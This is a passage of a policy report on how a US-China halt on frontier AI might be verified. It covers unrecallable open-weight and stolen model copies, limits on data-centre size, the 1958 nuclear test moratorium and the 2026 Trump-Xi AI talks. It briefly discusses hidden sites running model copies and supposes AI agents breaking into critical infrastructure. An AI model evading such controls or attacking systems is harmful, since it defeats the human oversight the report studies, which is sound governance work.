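| Whistleblowers and interviews | Anything the person knows | Whistleblower programmes in other fields |

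Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, thinks these problems can reinforce one another. A country that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, so opponents of the agreement in the other country demand more access, which makes the first country more afraid of spying. Better data analysis can make this cycle worse, because it helps inspectors extract secrets as well as catch cheating.

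### Copies that nobody can recall

The United States and China could agree to stop publishing the weights of new models, but a halt to an existing open-weight model would have to reach everyone in every country who had downloaded it. Those users include American companies. MacCarthy lists Airbnb, DoorDash and Perplexity among the firms that use Chinese models.

Theft also makes a halt hard to check, because the developer may not know that another copy exists. Suppose two governments agreed to delete a dangerous model that one of them had secretly stolen. If the other government deleted its copy, the thief would have the only one left. To guard against this, each government might keep a copy, even if it had stolen nothing.

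Controlling large data centres would limit the damage from both kinds of copy. If each copy needs 16 chips, a hidden site with 1,000 chips could run about 60 copies, while a site with 100,000 could run more than 6,000. An operator confined to small sites could not serve a mass market or run a very large group of agents, and would struggle to train a successor. But Baker and colleagues doubt that a frontier model must run at large scale to be dangerous. A few dozen copies might be enough for a serious cyberattack.

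The limit would also weaken over time. As chips and algorithms improve, a smaller site can do the same work, so governments would have to monitor smaller and smaller buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect efforts to find hidden sites to fail before efforts to track new chips or monitor known ones.

Governments could make open models harder to obtain. MacCarthy suggests barring cloud companies and sites such as Hugging Face from hosting foreign open models that haven't passed safety tests. That would stop most casual users but not someone who had already downloaded the model. He also wrote in July 2026 that China was moving towards keeping its most capable models closed. If it did, a halt agreed between the two governments could cover more of the newest systems.

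### The nuclear test moratorium

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted nuclear testing before they had agreed how to check the halt. That summer, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and concluded that about 180 monitoring stations could detect tests down to about five kilotons, a third of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. By early November all three countries had stopped testing while they negotiated a treaty, but they never built the network.

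The nuclear powers could already detect most above-ground tests from outside each other's territory, because the wind carried radioactive debris across borders. Small underground tests were harder to identify because they looked like earthquakes on a seismograph, and new data from American tests suggested that telling the two apart was harder than the scientists in Geneva had thought. American researchers then worked out that a bomb exploded in a large enough cavity would produce a much weaker signal. Daley recounts that opponents of a ban treated this as proof that a ban could not be verified, while supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity unnoticed.

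The moratorium lasted almost three years and ended with an open announcement, not the discovery of cheating. In December 1959, President Dwight Eisenhower declared that the United States was free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, exploded its first bomb two months later. Relations worsened when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane in 1960, and again during the Berlin crisis of 1961. At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb one or two days later. Within about two months, it had tested the most powerful bomb ever built.

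The other powers knew at once that the halt in nuclear testing was over, but they hadn't known that the Soviet Union was preparing to end it. Such a large series of tests takes months to organise, so the Soviet Union had a head start. An AI halt would have a similar weakness, because a developer could obey it while preparing its next training run, and could restart a stored model within hours.

When negotiations resumed, the number of inspections became an obstacle. By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three a year on Soviet soil and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley notes that neither came from a scientific calculation. The treaty they signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could detect them from outside, but allowed underground tests.

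A comparable AI agreement might ban only the largest training runs. But a nuclear test is a single event that sends debris or shock waves abroad, while a model can run unnoticed in one building for months. Only four countries had tested a bomb by 1963, whereas anyone with enough computing power can run an open-weight model. Daley adds that some nuclear agreements relied on each side accepting that the other could destroy it. A government that thinks a lead in AI could be permanent may doubt that a similar balance exists.

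The moratorium also required less of governments than switching off deployed AI would. Governments stopped testing new bombs but kept the ones they had, so they gave up none of their existing military power. The moratorium is therefore a better precedent for halting training than for withdrawing a system that an army already uses.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Less than two months before the 1963 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline so that their leaders could communicate in a crisis, but that agreement didn't limit any weapons. The AI agreement that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping reached in Washington in September 2026 is more like the hotline agreement than the treaty.

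According to the White House statement quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the U.S. and Chinese governments created a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

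An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked who would answer at each end of the line, and whether a stolen model or a market crash could count as an incident. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, cited in the same article, gives a good reason to settle such details. If AI agents broke into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how one government would convince the other that this wasn't a deliberate attack.

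Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November, before the next meeting, that the United States and China expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the last day of the Asia-Pacific summit. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

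The most specific result was about military AI. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reported that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. But TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring it from outside would be very hard, since a missile looks the same whether a person or a computer approved its launch.

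Neither the September agreement nor the military understanding requires anyone to halt training, withdraw a model or admit inspectors. In September Trump had ruled out slowing down, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting his administration tightened limits on China's remote access to advanced chips. The warning channel could still help to end an emergency. If China reported that an American system was attacking its computers, American officials could order the operator to switch it off, but those officials would decide whether to do so.

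Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told AFP before the meeting that an AI arms-control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Researchers can test ways of checking such a treaty before one exists. Daley points to an international group of scientists who spent two decades developing methods that negotiators later used in a treaty banning all nuclear tests. He thinks work on AI would have to move much faster and could begin with separate national trials or unofficial exercises.
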